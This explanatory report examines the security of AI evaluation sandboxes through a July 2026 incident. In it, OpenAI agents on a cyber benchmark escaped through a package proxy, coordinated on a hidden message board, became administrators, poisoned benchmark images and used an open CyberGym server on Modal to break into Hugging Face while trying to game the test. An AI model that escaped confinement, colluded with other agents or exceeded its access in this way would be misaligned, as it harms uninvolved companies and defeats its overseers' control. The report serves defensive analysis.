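# Security of Model-Evaluation Infrastructure: How Code-Execution Sandboxes Become Attack Surfaces

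## How model evaluations run untrusted code

Developers and researchers test what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. When the task is to write or attack software, scoring usually means running code that nobody has checked. In July 2026, a server that runs such code was used in a break-in. OpenAI was giving a cybersecurity test to agents (models that work through long tasks by issuing commands and reading the output). Some of them escaped the network meant to confine them, took over a code-running server that a stranger had left open on the internet, and used it to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI field. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had connected the intrusion with OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Redwood Research,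 which investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, counts about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, out of tens of thousands launched. Hugging Face believes they were trying to get the test's answers, according to a timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Neither Hugging Face nor the owner of the open server had any part in the test. If an evaluation server accepts code from anywhere, anyone who finds it can use its computing power and network address to attack others, including companies that have nothing to do with the evaluation.

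### CyberGym and ExploitGym

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, and the server they took over had the name of an older benchmark, CyberGym. Both benchmarks come from overlapping groups of researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley.

The CyberGym benchmark (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 security bugs from 188 open-source projects. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random input to open-source programs and records what makes them crash. For each bug, the agent receives a short description and the program's source code from before the fix, typically several hundred thousand lines. It has to produce a proof of concept, which here means an input file that crashes the program by triggering that particular bug. Anthropic and the makers of the Kimi and GLM models report CyberGym scores when they release new models, so copies of the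 benchmark run in many places.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops: it gives the agent an input that already triggers the bug and has it build a working exploit, code that uses the bug to run commands with rights the agent should not have. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 involve the Linux kernel. Most of the 520 come from CyberGym, which detects crashes using sanitizers, checks that the compiler builds into a program to halt it at its first memory error. Sanitizers would also stop an exploit, so the ExploitGym team rebuilt every program without them. In May 2026 the best performers, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 157 and 120 tasks with two hours for each task.

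### One task from prompt to score

One CyberGym task involves GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program that failed to check the length of a data block in one image format. Wang and colleagues include a run in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved the task.

An evaluation run begins in the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, runs its output and scores the result. Whoever conducts the evaluation controls the machine the harness runs on. The Berkeley group used a server with two 96-core processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory. The model usually runs elsewhere. The harness sends the prompt to an inference API, the network service that passes requests to the model, and gets back text, including commands to run. The harness therefore needs a network route to the API, often across the public internet, and a credential, which is a key, password or token that proves who is making a request.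 The Berkeley group used vendors' APIs for some models and hosted others itself.

The commands run in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the code inside it. Both benchmarks build their sandboxes from containers. A container is an isolated group of processes with its own files and network settings, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in that shared kernel can let code in one container take control of the host and everything else running there. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel; a micro-VM is a small, fast-starting version. In ExploitGym's kernel tasks, the agent must exploit a kernel, which the benchmark runs in a separate virtual machine for each connection.

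Evaluators run many of these sandboxes at once. Inspect Evals has a version of the *CyberGym* benchmark for Inspect, the evaluation harness of the UK's AI Security Institute. A run recorded by Inspect Evals in May 2026 covered all 1,507 tasks in about eleven hours, an average of one every 26 seconds, which required many sandboxes running in parallel.

In the GraphicsMagick task, the sandbox belongs to the evaluator and contains the source code, the description, some instructions and a script for submitting the result. The sandbox doesn't need the API key as long as the harness runs outside it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* describes how OpenAI's toolkit for building agents separates the harness from the sandbox to keep credentials out of the environment where model-written code runs. An agent program that runs inside the sandbox must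 be able to reach the inference API from there, and it often needs a key as well.

Partway through the run, GPT-4.1 wanted to inspect a sample image byte by byte. The tool for that was missing, so it installed one from a public package repository. Programmers do this all day, but it requires egress, network traffic leaving the environment, from a machine that is supposed to be sealed. The two ways of handling it differ in where the internet connection sits:

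- In ExploitGym, each agent's traffic passes through an egress proxy with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with all others blocked. The list covers the Ubuntu and Python package repositories and the tools for building V8. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction, security and the risk that agents would look up answers on the web.
- OpenAI used a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores packages for machines without internet access. It ran Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog, on its own infrastructure. Many workloads shared a single credential for it, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident.

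A package proxy downloads packages for the sandboxes so that they don't need internet access. The proxy belongs to the evaluator and connects to both the sandboxes and the internet, and every agent that needs a package can send it requests.

GPT-4.1 next wrote an input file and sent it to the submission server, a service that accepts code or files from a model under test, runs them and returns the outcome. The first file caused no crash, but a slightly altered one did. Berkeley's submission server ran on the same machine as the agents, and its environments took up about 10 terabytes of disk. The Inspect version divides the work among four containers on two networks. The agent's container can reach only a routing container, which passes files to the vulnerable and repaired versions of the program on a private network that excludes the agent's container. A submission server has to accept connections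 from the sandbox, but it has no comparable need to connect to the internet or accept connections from it.

The Berkeley group compiled each CyberGym program in advance, in versions from before and after the repair, so the submission server only has to run a finished program on the submitted file. Some agents also compile a copy in their own sandbox. For most tasks, accepting an input file is probably much safer than accepting a program, since the sanitizers stop the target at the first memory error. But 42 of the tasks target mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby programming language, and an interpreter's input is itself a script. ExploitGym excludes such targets because running arbitrary code on them takes no exploit. For the mruby tasks, a CyberGym submission server runs programs written by the sender, so it needs confinement as strict as the agent's own sandbox.

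ExploitGym puts its targets in separate containers too. Ordinary target programs run under an account with almost no privileges, and reading the flag, a freshly generated secret value, requires higher privileges. The agent can attack a target repeatedly and have a controller server reset it to a clean state.

CyberGym's scorer runs the submitted file against the old and repaired versions of the program, and counts it as a success if only the old version crashes with a sanitizer report. ExploitGym requires the correct flag, and then an AI agent acting as judge reads the whole record of the run and the files the tested agent made, to check that the exploit used the intended bug. The judge therefore needs access to an inference API, and a credential for it, while it reads material written by the model under test. The scoring side also holds the material that would be most useful to an agent,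 which in CyberGym includes the repaired program and a reference solution for every task.

### Where the untrusted code comes from

Most of the code in such a run comes from the model, and it need not be hostile to do things the evaluator did not plan for. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in ExploitGym, and the judges found that for 90 of them it had used a different bug from the one in the task. Wang and colleagues describe agents that switched to a more powerful flaw they found next to the intended one, and a few that gave up on the intended bug and looked for new ones. The evaluator can predict the goal of a run much better than they can predict what code will execute during it.

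Untrusted code can also come from outsiders. A submission server built for one team's agents will run a stranger's files if it is reachable from the internet and requires no login. Hosting companies such as Modal, E2B and Daytona run outsiders' code as a business, renting sandboxes to many customers, or tenants, who share the same underlying machines. These companies have to assume that some tenant will try to reach another tenant's data.

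The material that a server loads for its own purposes is easier to overlook. Inspect's CyberGym downloads its dataset (236 gigabytes in full) from Hugging Face unless the evaluator already has a copy, and sandboxes install packages that other people wrote. Rapid7, a security company, points out that models, datasets, loading scripts and evaluation files look like research material but often behave like executable code. Some file formats contain instructions that the loading program follows, so a server that opens such a file can end up running its author's commands. In July, Hugging Face's production servers ran the agents' commands after processing datasets that the agents had prepared.

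### Who runs, who maintains and who hosts

Three parties can share responsibility for an evaluation: the evaluator who runs it, the researchers who maintain the benchmark, and the company or university that supplies the computers. Practically the same people filled all three roles in the original CyberGym experiments, but different parties filled them in July 2026.

| Deployment | Runs the evaluation | Maintains the benchmark | Hosts the computers |
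|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, published experiments | Berkeley group | Berkeley group | One server at the group's disposal |
| ExploitGym, published experiments | The academic authors, with Anthropic and OpenAI assisting on some runs | The academic authors | Google Cloud and a separate server |
| ExploitGym at OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI | The academic authors, who had no part in this run | OpenAI |
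| Open server labelled CyberGym, July 2026 | Unknown customer of Modal | Berkeley group, for the original software | Modal |

The last row caused some confusion. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, says that the company's platform "was not compromised in any way" and that a customer had left the opening. In The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026), a creator of the benchmark says that many instances of CyberGym exist and that he does not know who set this one up. The customer had also changed the software. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face's correction of 30 July noted an access point on the server that the original CyberGym software does not have. So the maintainers could not have closed the hole by updating their own code, and Modal's isolation between tenants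 was not involved. Only the customer who deployed the server could have required a login.

Model developers also outsource evaluations. OpenAI, for example, describes having outside companies run cyber evaluations of its models. The developer then depends on a test network that someone else configured.

### Why the safeguards are off

Commercial models are trained to refuse many requests for help with attacks, and separate programs called classifiers screen traffic and block dangerous exchanges. Evaluators of cyber capability turn the classifiers off to measure what a model could do for someone who got past these protections. Developers need this measurement to decide how strong the protections must be.

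ExploitGym tested GPT-5.5 with and without OpenAI's default filters. When on, the filters stopped the model before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. With the filters off, it solved 120 tasks. The first result measures the filters and almost nothing about the model. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments under programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic lift the filters for approved security research. This did not remove the models' trained refusals, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. In July, OpenAI went further by running its models without the production classifiers and with reduced refusals.

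Removing a model's safeguards is a sound way to measure its capability, but it makes safety depend entirely on the sandbox and the surrounding network, in a test of the model's ability to break out of confinement. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from SANS Internet Storm Center, first advises defenders to treat evaluation harnesses and agent sandboxes as security-relevant environments. Removing every safeguard may also not have been necessary. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's system-level production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. A model's ExploitGym score depends on its being free to attack its assigned target, so a check that stopped it from attacking anything else would not affect the score.

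### How an intrusion spreads

Intruders rarely start on the machine that holds what they want. The first machine or account they control is called a foothold, and moving from there to connected systems is called lateral movement. Intruders can gain a foothold through remote code execution, which means running their own commands on someone else's machine over a network. Submission servers are designed to let anyone whose files they accept do this. Intruders can also use credentials that their owners accidentally published, and OpenAI's agents collected several of these belonging to Hugging Face users.

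How far an intruder can get from a compromised sandbox depends largely on the credentials they can reach. Many cloud machines can query a metadata service, an internal address that provides details of the machine and temporary credentials for it, so code that was only supposed to process a file may be able to obtain the machine's own access rights. An intruder can do much less from a sandbox with no credentials and no route to such a service.

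In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an intruder gets a server to send a network request of the intruder's choosing, without running any code on that server. The request has the server's network access and sometimes its credentials. Servers that fetch things for others, such as package proxies, are natural targets. If an intruder can make a package proxy fetch from an address outside its intended list, a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access gains some.

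Updates protect against flaws that the software's maker knows about. A zero-day is a flaw the maker doesn't know about when someone exploits it, so there is no update to install, and the defender has to rely on limits to what the compromised software can reach. OpenAI's package proxy had several zero-days and was connected to the internet.

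## OpenAI's package proxy: how agents left an isolated network

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of OpenAI's network through Artifactory, its package proxy. Other agents, in OpenAI's training runs, had reached outside addresses through the proxy on 26 May, more than six weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

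### The design

OpenAI trained and tested models in what it calls a container-as-a-service environment. Each run got its own container, with a command line, Python and whatever else the task required. OpenAI enforced the network rules outside the container, so an agent that took full control of its container still could not change them. The rules varied by task. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a service called WebCache, which applied central restrictions. OpenAI says these arrangements balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

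Containers installed packages through Artifactory instead of contacting public repositories, which also made runs more reliable. But Artifactory itself needed an internet connection to do this.

Because the runs shared a credential, Artifactory could not identify individual agents by their logins. It also does not keep its users' activity separate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An agent that looked through the stored packages could see what other agents had requested. OpenAI intended to isolate most agents from one another as well as from the internet, but nothing on the package server enforced this.

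### A message board on the package server

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the run had no internet access. After long reasoning, the agent attempted server-side request forgery (SSRF) by trying to make Artifactory fetch the files for it. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. OpenAI also lists a file written by an agent on 20 April, without explaining it.

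On 12 May, an agent in another training task needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on Artifactory asking for an upload. The next day, agents exploring the server found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. Agents used it to ask for files, and later to exchange credentials and techniques for getting out of the isolated network.

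The board worked without any vulnerability, because the shared credential let agents write to the server and every other agent could read what they wrote. Installing packages requires no write access, so a read-only credential for each run would probably have stopped the notes of May, but it would not have closed the channel entirely. A package proxy keeps a record of what it fetches for one client, and other clients can find that record, so a client can leave a message by requesting an item with a meaningful name. In July, as METR explains, agents could leave messages with only the rights they needed to install packages. To keep the agents apart, OpenAI would have had to give each run its own store, or at least use a store that clients could not browse.

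### How a proxy passes on its internet access

On 26 May agents succeeded with server-side request forgery (SSRF), partly by using information from the message board. They made Artifactory send requests to addresses of their choice and return the responses. The firewall around a sandbox checks where each connection goes, and it allowed connections to Artifactory because agents needed packages. Artifactory's connections to outside addresses did not pass through this firewall, which therefore could not distinguish web browsing from package installation.

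*A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), an analysis by the software-development platform company GitLab, concludes that, in general, if sandboxed code can take over a destination on the allowlist, it can reach everything that destination can reach. People who write allowlists usually ask what data could leave through each entry, but seldom what the entry can itself connect to. OpenAI's allowlist for these runs had essentially one entry, which could connect to the whole internet.

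Such a flaw could occur in many places in Artifactory, because it supports many package formats and has separate code for working out where packages in each format come from. Between 27 July and 25 August, JFrog published advisories for six SSRF flaws in Artifactory. Five of them each concern a single package format or repository type, and fixing one of the six does not fix the others.

SSRF can also reach interfaces on the server itself. On 12 June agents got Artifactory to query its own internal interface, which accepts requests only from the same machine. Programmers often give such interfaces weak checks because they assume that requests from the same machine are legitimate.

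The proxy lacked a limit on its own outbound traffic. GitLab recommends restricting a proxy to the package repositories it serves. With that restriction, the SSRF of 26 May would have given the agents access to far less of the internet.

On the same day, agents that had permission to read the web through WebCache found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and to set up a small relay program on its application-hosting service, then sent a Google search through the relay. WebCache evidently forwarded requests to change other sites as well as requests to read them. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode is connected with the July attack.

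### Administrator access and a missed alert

On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym became administrators of Artifactory. Artifactory gives its users tokens that state what the holder may do and are signed to prove that the server issued them. An old function that exchanges expiring tokens for new ones did not check the signature properly, so an agent that held only the shared credential could obtain an administrator's token. Within 22 minutes of the first success, agents had created two administrator accounts. By 29 June they were running commands on the server itself through plugins, which are scripts that an administrator can install to extend Artifactory. Containers that only download packages never need the token-exchange function, so OpenAI could have blocked their access to it without affecting installations.

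On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and OpenAI does not explain why. Perhaps scanning looked normal in a test of hacking skill, but the responders had also seen agents communicating and moving through the network, which was not part of the test. The agents had been administrators since the previous evening and remained so for eight more days.

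The agents were discovered because they overloaded the server, which stopped responding late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account, unfamiliar repositories and the plugins. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July they rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared credential from new runs, blocked access to the faulty token function and limited the kinds of request agents could send. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

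One team noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, and a different team handled the July incident. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or grasp what the communication between agents meant. They dealt with a compromised server, closed the route by which agents had become administrators, and restarted the tests with a proxy that still had its own internet connection.

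At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent opened a public bug-tracking site through it. OpenAI attributes this to a different unknown flaw from the one it had just blocked. By that afternoon agents had a message board again, writing messages into folder names, which they could do without logging in. The rebuild had erased the old board, but most of the agents now came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet route were open. The model had earned rewards in some training tasks for probing and exploiting its surroundings, and OpenAI thinks its training probably made using Artifactory as a message board a more obvious idea to it.

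On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory. From there, agents went on to the open CyberGym server on Modal and then to Hugging Face's production systems.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) instead presents repair speed as the leading factor in security and says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, which it does not date. If JFrog means the outage of early July, the speed made little difference. OpenAI closed the token flaw within about a day of finding it, but agents had already been exploiting it for nine days, and they found another way out almost as soon as they could try again. A quick patch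 helps other customers who run the same software, but it did not confine agents that could find the next flaw within two days.

### About 1,200 agents

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher to its offices for six days in all. They found that one agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had opened the main message board on the evening of 8 July with a request for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, including the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face, and they had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

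The usual reasoning about a sandbox considers one intruder in one container, which doesn't account for this many agents working together. The agents divided up the work, and one coordinator handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. When one agent found working Hugging Face credentials, hundreds of others could use them. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU-hours.

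METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because many of their transcripts have gaps, METR estimates that it could read a bit over 90% of the activity. Its interpretations are less certain than these counts, because many transcripts ran to millions of words and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol made errors that they caught only later. It was also one of the two models under investigation, so it might have misled them on purpose. METR saw no sign of that but could not rule it out. OpenAI also set the dates under review, which left out the events of May and the attack on its own systems after 13 July.

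### Tasks that nobody could solve

ExploitGym requires agents to exploit a particular bug, and some of its bugs probably cannot be exploited. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate the share at 30 to 40%. OpenAI checked its records and found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no OpenAI model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some OpenAI model had solved.

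The comparison cannot separate impossible tasks from difficult ones, because an unsolved task may still be solvable. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. It had given some agents budgets far larger than those in its public products, to measure the most that its models could do. Whether a task was impossible or only difficult, the agents had no good way to stop. The test rewarded a captured flag, so an agent that correctly reported its task as impossible would have scored the same as one that failed. The tasks that led to the first notes in May were also impossible, but they involved a spreadsheet and a protein file rather than hacking.

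Most of these agents did not need Hugging Face to find the flags. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to compute them, because the published benchmark code shows how they are generated. METR reports that one agent's real flag matched a value computed with the default setting, which suggests that OpenAI's deployment had kept that setting. A private value for each run would have prevented agents from computing the flags this way.

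The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, though, and expected a judge to reject any flag that they had not captured with the intended bug. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. On 21 July, OpenAI had instead written that its models broke in to obtain test solutions. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include the judge, so the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flags, and the attack did not improve their scores.

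### Poisoned benchmark images

Some agents tried to replace the target instead of exploiting it. Containers start from images, which are packaged copies of a program and its files, and OpenAI's evaluations fetched CyberGym images through Artifactory. Beginning on 9 July, agents exploited a zero-day in how Artifactory stored images. The flaw made Artifactory interpret a request one way when determining where to store the image and another way when determining where to download it from. Artifactory therefore downloaded an image that the agents had published under another company's customer account and stored it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image.

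If OpenAI's system had then started or restarted a target container, it could have run the agents' image automatically. The agent would have controlled the program it was supposed to attack, so its success would have been worthless as a measurement. Other runs that requested the same image could have received the substitute. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any workload pulled or ran the image. METR, which studied the agents' side of the same effort, saw them build modified targets and try ways to deliver them through Artifactory, but never saw a delivery succeed.

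An allowlist of package sources might not have prevented this, since the substitute came from a public image store, the kind of source package proxies are meant to provide access to. Requesting the image by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents instead of by name would have been more useful, because container software then rejects any image that does not match.

### From one container to the whole cluster

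On 13 July agents took over the rebuilt Artifactory server through another flaw, and OpenAI did not notice for six days. When the server processed certain Ruby packages, it turned the data inside them into program objects before checking that this was safe, a flaw known as unsafe deserialisation. The agents used it to run their own code on the server and copy the key it used to sign tokens. With that key they could forge administrator tokens with valid signatures, whereas in June they had relied on a missing signature check.

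The worst damage inside OpenAI came on 19 July. Artifactory ran in containers on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed as one system. Agents already running code in one of these containers recognised that the host machine's Linux kernel had a recently published vulnerability, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded a public exploit, adapted it and gained full control of the host, because a container shares its host's kernel. From there they moved to other systems and became administrators of the cluster.

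Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. They created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the internal network to the internet. According to OpenAI, agents read the secrets at 14:43 UTC and took over the host at 15:59, so they had probably compromised another machine before they used the kernel flaw. In a separate run the same day, agents from a different internal model found the stolen signing key and the forging code among files that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. They used the key to make themselves administrators again.

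At 12:03 UTC that day, OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's cloud permissions. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Nearly all of the damage just described occurred in the five and a half hours between the alert and that response. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages.

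On 20 July, nine days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face replied to the warning that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI was still holding back some of its model work in late August, including the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

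### Bad design or unknown flaws

OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, described the test setting as a "highly isolated environment". A week later the company added that its models had no direct internet access there and had needed a zero-day vulnerability to get out. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins, in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, calls the announcement publicity first and an apology second. GitLab objects to the design, arguing that the agents could reach the whole internet because the proxy could.

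JFrog's advisories support OpenAI's claim that the flaws were new. Software makers give each published vulnerability a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue.

| Flaw in Artifactory | When agents used it | Identifier | JFrog's severity rating | Advisory published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRF | From 26 May, and again from 8 July | None given by OpenAI; JFrog lists six SSRF flaws | Low to high | 27 July and 25 August |
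| Faulty signature check when renewing a token | 26 June | CVE-2026-65616 | High | 27 July |
| Image stored under the wrong name | From 9 July | CVE-2026-66384 | Medium | 12 August |
| Unsafe deserialisation of package data | 13 July | Probably CVE-2026-65617 | High | 27 July |

OpenAI gives a CVE number only for the image flaw. GitLab matched the token flaw to CVE-2026-65616, and JFrog's description of a non-administrator obtaining a signed administrator token fits OpenAI's account. However, GitLab wrote before OpenAI published its full report, and it treats the June and July escapes as one. JFrog fixed the token flaw in version 7.146.27 and the image flaw in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. These fixes were not available to OpenAI before it or its agents found the flaws.

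Flaws of the same classes had appeared in Artifactory before. JFrog disclosed an unsafe-deserialisation flaw in 2022. In May 2024 it disclosed one that let a low-privileged user gain administrative access by creating tokens, and in August 2024 one that allowed cache poisoning. It rated both 2024 flaws critical. As a stopgap for the second, it suggested disabling anonymous access or removing anonymous users' permission to write to the cache. Between 27 July and 28 August 2026 it published 43 advisories for Artifactory, having published only one in the nearly two years before. Some of these came from OpenAI, whose models had gone on to look for more flaws as part of its review. In the post *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the independent programmer Willison (2026) counts eight advisories in one release that credit OpenAI staff. Artifactory evidently had many flaws to find, and OpenAI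 had connected the server to agents whose test consisted of exploiting software.

Willison concludes that the strongest models, without extra guardrails, will find an exploit wherever one exists. If so, evaluators have to assume that agents can take over any complex service they can reach, and an unknown flaw is a weak excuse for inadequate safeguards behind it. Several of the failures did not involve an unknown flaw at all. OpenAI chose to use the shared credential, the kernel vulnerability of 19 July was public, and the staff who saw the warning of 27 June let the run continue. OpenAI's reply explains how agents got through the proxy, but not why nothing else stood between a compromised proxy and the internet. By August the company had largely accepted this criticism. Its technical report acknowledges that denying direct internet access is insufficient when agents can reach and exploit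 shared services, and OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment.

Other organisations still run package proxies of this kind. On 28 August, JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-82329, a critical flaw in Artifactory. Under the default configuration, anyone who can reach an Artifactory server over the network may become its administrator without logging in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

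## The CyberGym server on Modal: an open endpoint used as a base

On 8 July, OpenAI's agents gained limited internet access through the package proxy. They could load web pages but apparently could not submit forms or send data, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction by eight researchers based on traces the agents had left on public websites. To attack another company, the agents needed a computer outside OpenAI that could run their programs and had unrestricted internet access. On 9 July they took over such a computer at Modal, a sandbox-hosting company, and used it as their base until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

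### An application that ran anyone's code

Modal describes the server as a customer's own application, designed by the customer to compile and run code submitted by anyone on the internet in a Modal sandbox. The fault was that its public endpoint executed code without requiring a login.

The extra endpoint that Hugging Face noticed probably compiled and ran any source code sent to it, since Modal mentions compiling, but neither company says so explicitly. The Berkeley group's own server runs only prebuilt programs, so the extra endpoint would have let senders choose the program as well as its input.

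Submitted code also ran as root, with full administrator control inside the container, although compiling and running a program does not require root access. The container could open connections to the rest of the internet.

### Two clocks for 9 July

OpenAI and Hugging Face both reconstructed the takeover, and their times differ by hours. Hugging Face's times here are those that Dubach gives.

| 9 July, UTC | OpenAI's record | Hugging Face's reconstruction |
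|---|---|---|
| 02:28 | | First recovered action of the campaign |
| 03:32 | Agents share an API key and instructions for exploiting the server | |
| 04:01 | | First recovered command run as root |
| 08:30 | First code execution on the server | |
| 11:34 | First confirmed root access, one command per submission | |
| 20:16 | Two agents have an interactive root shell | |

The two companies worked from different evidence. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal container while stopping the intrusion, according to its summary in Schneier. OpenAI had its package server and its own agents' records, in which METR found gaps. Each "first" in the table is therefore the earliest event the company could find, and the real first may have come earlier.

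Hugging Face's timeline is probably more accurate for the start of the intrusion. In OpenAI's timeline, agents shared full instructions for exploiting the server five hours before the first code ran on it. That is possible only if somebody wrote the instructions without testing them or OpenAI missed the test. The gap over root access is harder to measure because accounts of the event at 04:01 differ. Dubach describes it as a single command, while Crosley, in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, describes it as a root shell, which lets an intruder keep entering commands. The timelines differ by seven and a half hours if Dubach is right and by sixteen if Crosley is.

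On either timeline, the agents controlled the container for about two days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, early on 11 July. During that time, the server's owner could have ended the campaign by switching it off. Modal does not say when it learned of the misuse.

OpenAI reports that the agents took almost nine hours to get from one root command per submission to an interactive shell. An interactive session requires a container that keeps running and a connection to the outside. Limiting each submission to a short run in a fresh container would have made the session much harder to keep, and blocking outbound traffic would probably have prevented it.

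### An unknown owner and an unexplained key

Modal has not named its customer, and it declined to comment when Axios asked about the link to CyberGym. OpenAI's technical report has since identified the server as a CyberGym application, without naming its owner. Hugging Face's account also became more specific. In the early version that Willison quotes, the agents abused an external sandbox on a third-party provider's infrastructure. In the later version that Schneier quotes, they abused a harness that a user of the provider was hosting.

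The nearest thing to a statement from the Berkeley group is a Bloomberg interview, reprinted by The Star, with Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind both benchmarks. He says that whoever set up the server clearly did not secure it properly, since anyone on the internet could reach it. He adds that models had cheated on ExploitGym before, but only inside the sandbox and the repositories they were given, and that he had not seen one enter a third party's infrastructure.

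The owner has not come forward, and probably only they know how long the endpoint was open, whether other strangers had used it before OpenAI's agents did, and what files or credentials the container held. Modal reports that no other customer's workloads were affected, but that does not establish what this customer lost.

The owner could also explain the API key in OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI and Modal agree that the endpoint required no authentication, yet agents posted a CyberGym API key on the message board along with the instructions. Reports from late July also suggest that credentials were involved. OpenAI announced on 28 July that its agents had broken into four accounts at four services, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the services, according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). IMDA,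 Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, describes the four as accounts that the agents reached with exposed credentials, and includes the Modal customer's infrastructure among them.

One explanation is that the application had several endpoints and only some of them checked for a key. A CyberGym deployment has a reason to work this way, because the model under test must be able to submit files but must not reach the repaired programs and reference solutions. If the customer then added an unprotected endpoint for compiling code, the application could have had both a key and an open endpoint. Agents looking for benchmark solutions would have had a reason to pass along a key to the rest of the application.

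The key may also have been a default that came with the software or appeared in public code, in which case OpenAI and Modal could fairly describe the server as open. The customer would then have needed a new secret for this deployment, whereas under the first explanation it needed the same check on every endpoint. The extra endpoint that Hugging Face found supports the first explanation, but nobody has published enough to decide.

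### What the container was good for

Modal's isolation confined the agents to one customer's container. They could still do a great deal from inside it.

The first advantage was persistence. Before it knew the source, Hugging Face described the attack as the work of a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which lose their files and connections when a run ends. A machine outside OpenAI kept them, and any agent that had read the instructions on the message board could continue where another had stopped.

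The container could also send any kind of request to any address, which the route through the package proxy apparently did not allow. OpenAI observed agents querying other companies' services with credentials that had already leaked, passing requests through short-lived tunnels, and returning results through public text-sharing sites and Hugging Face repositories. To the receiving services, these requests came from a machine at Modal.

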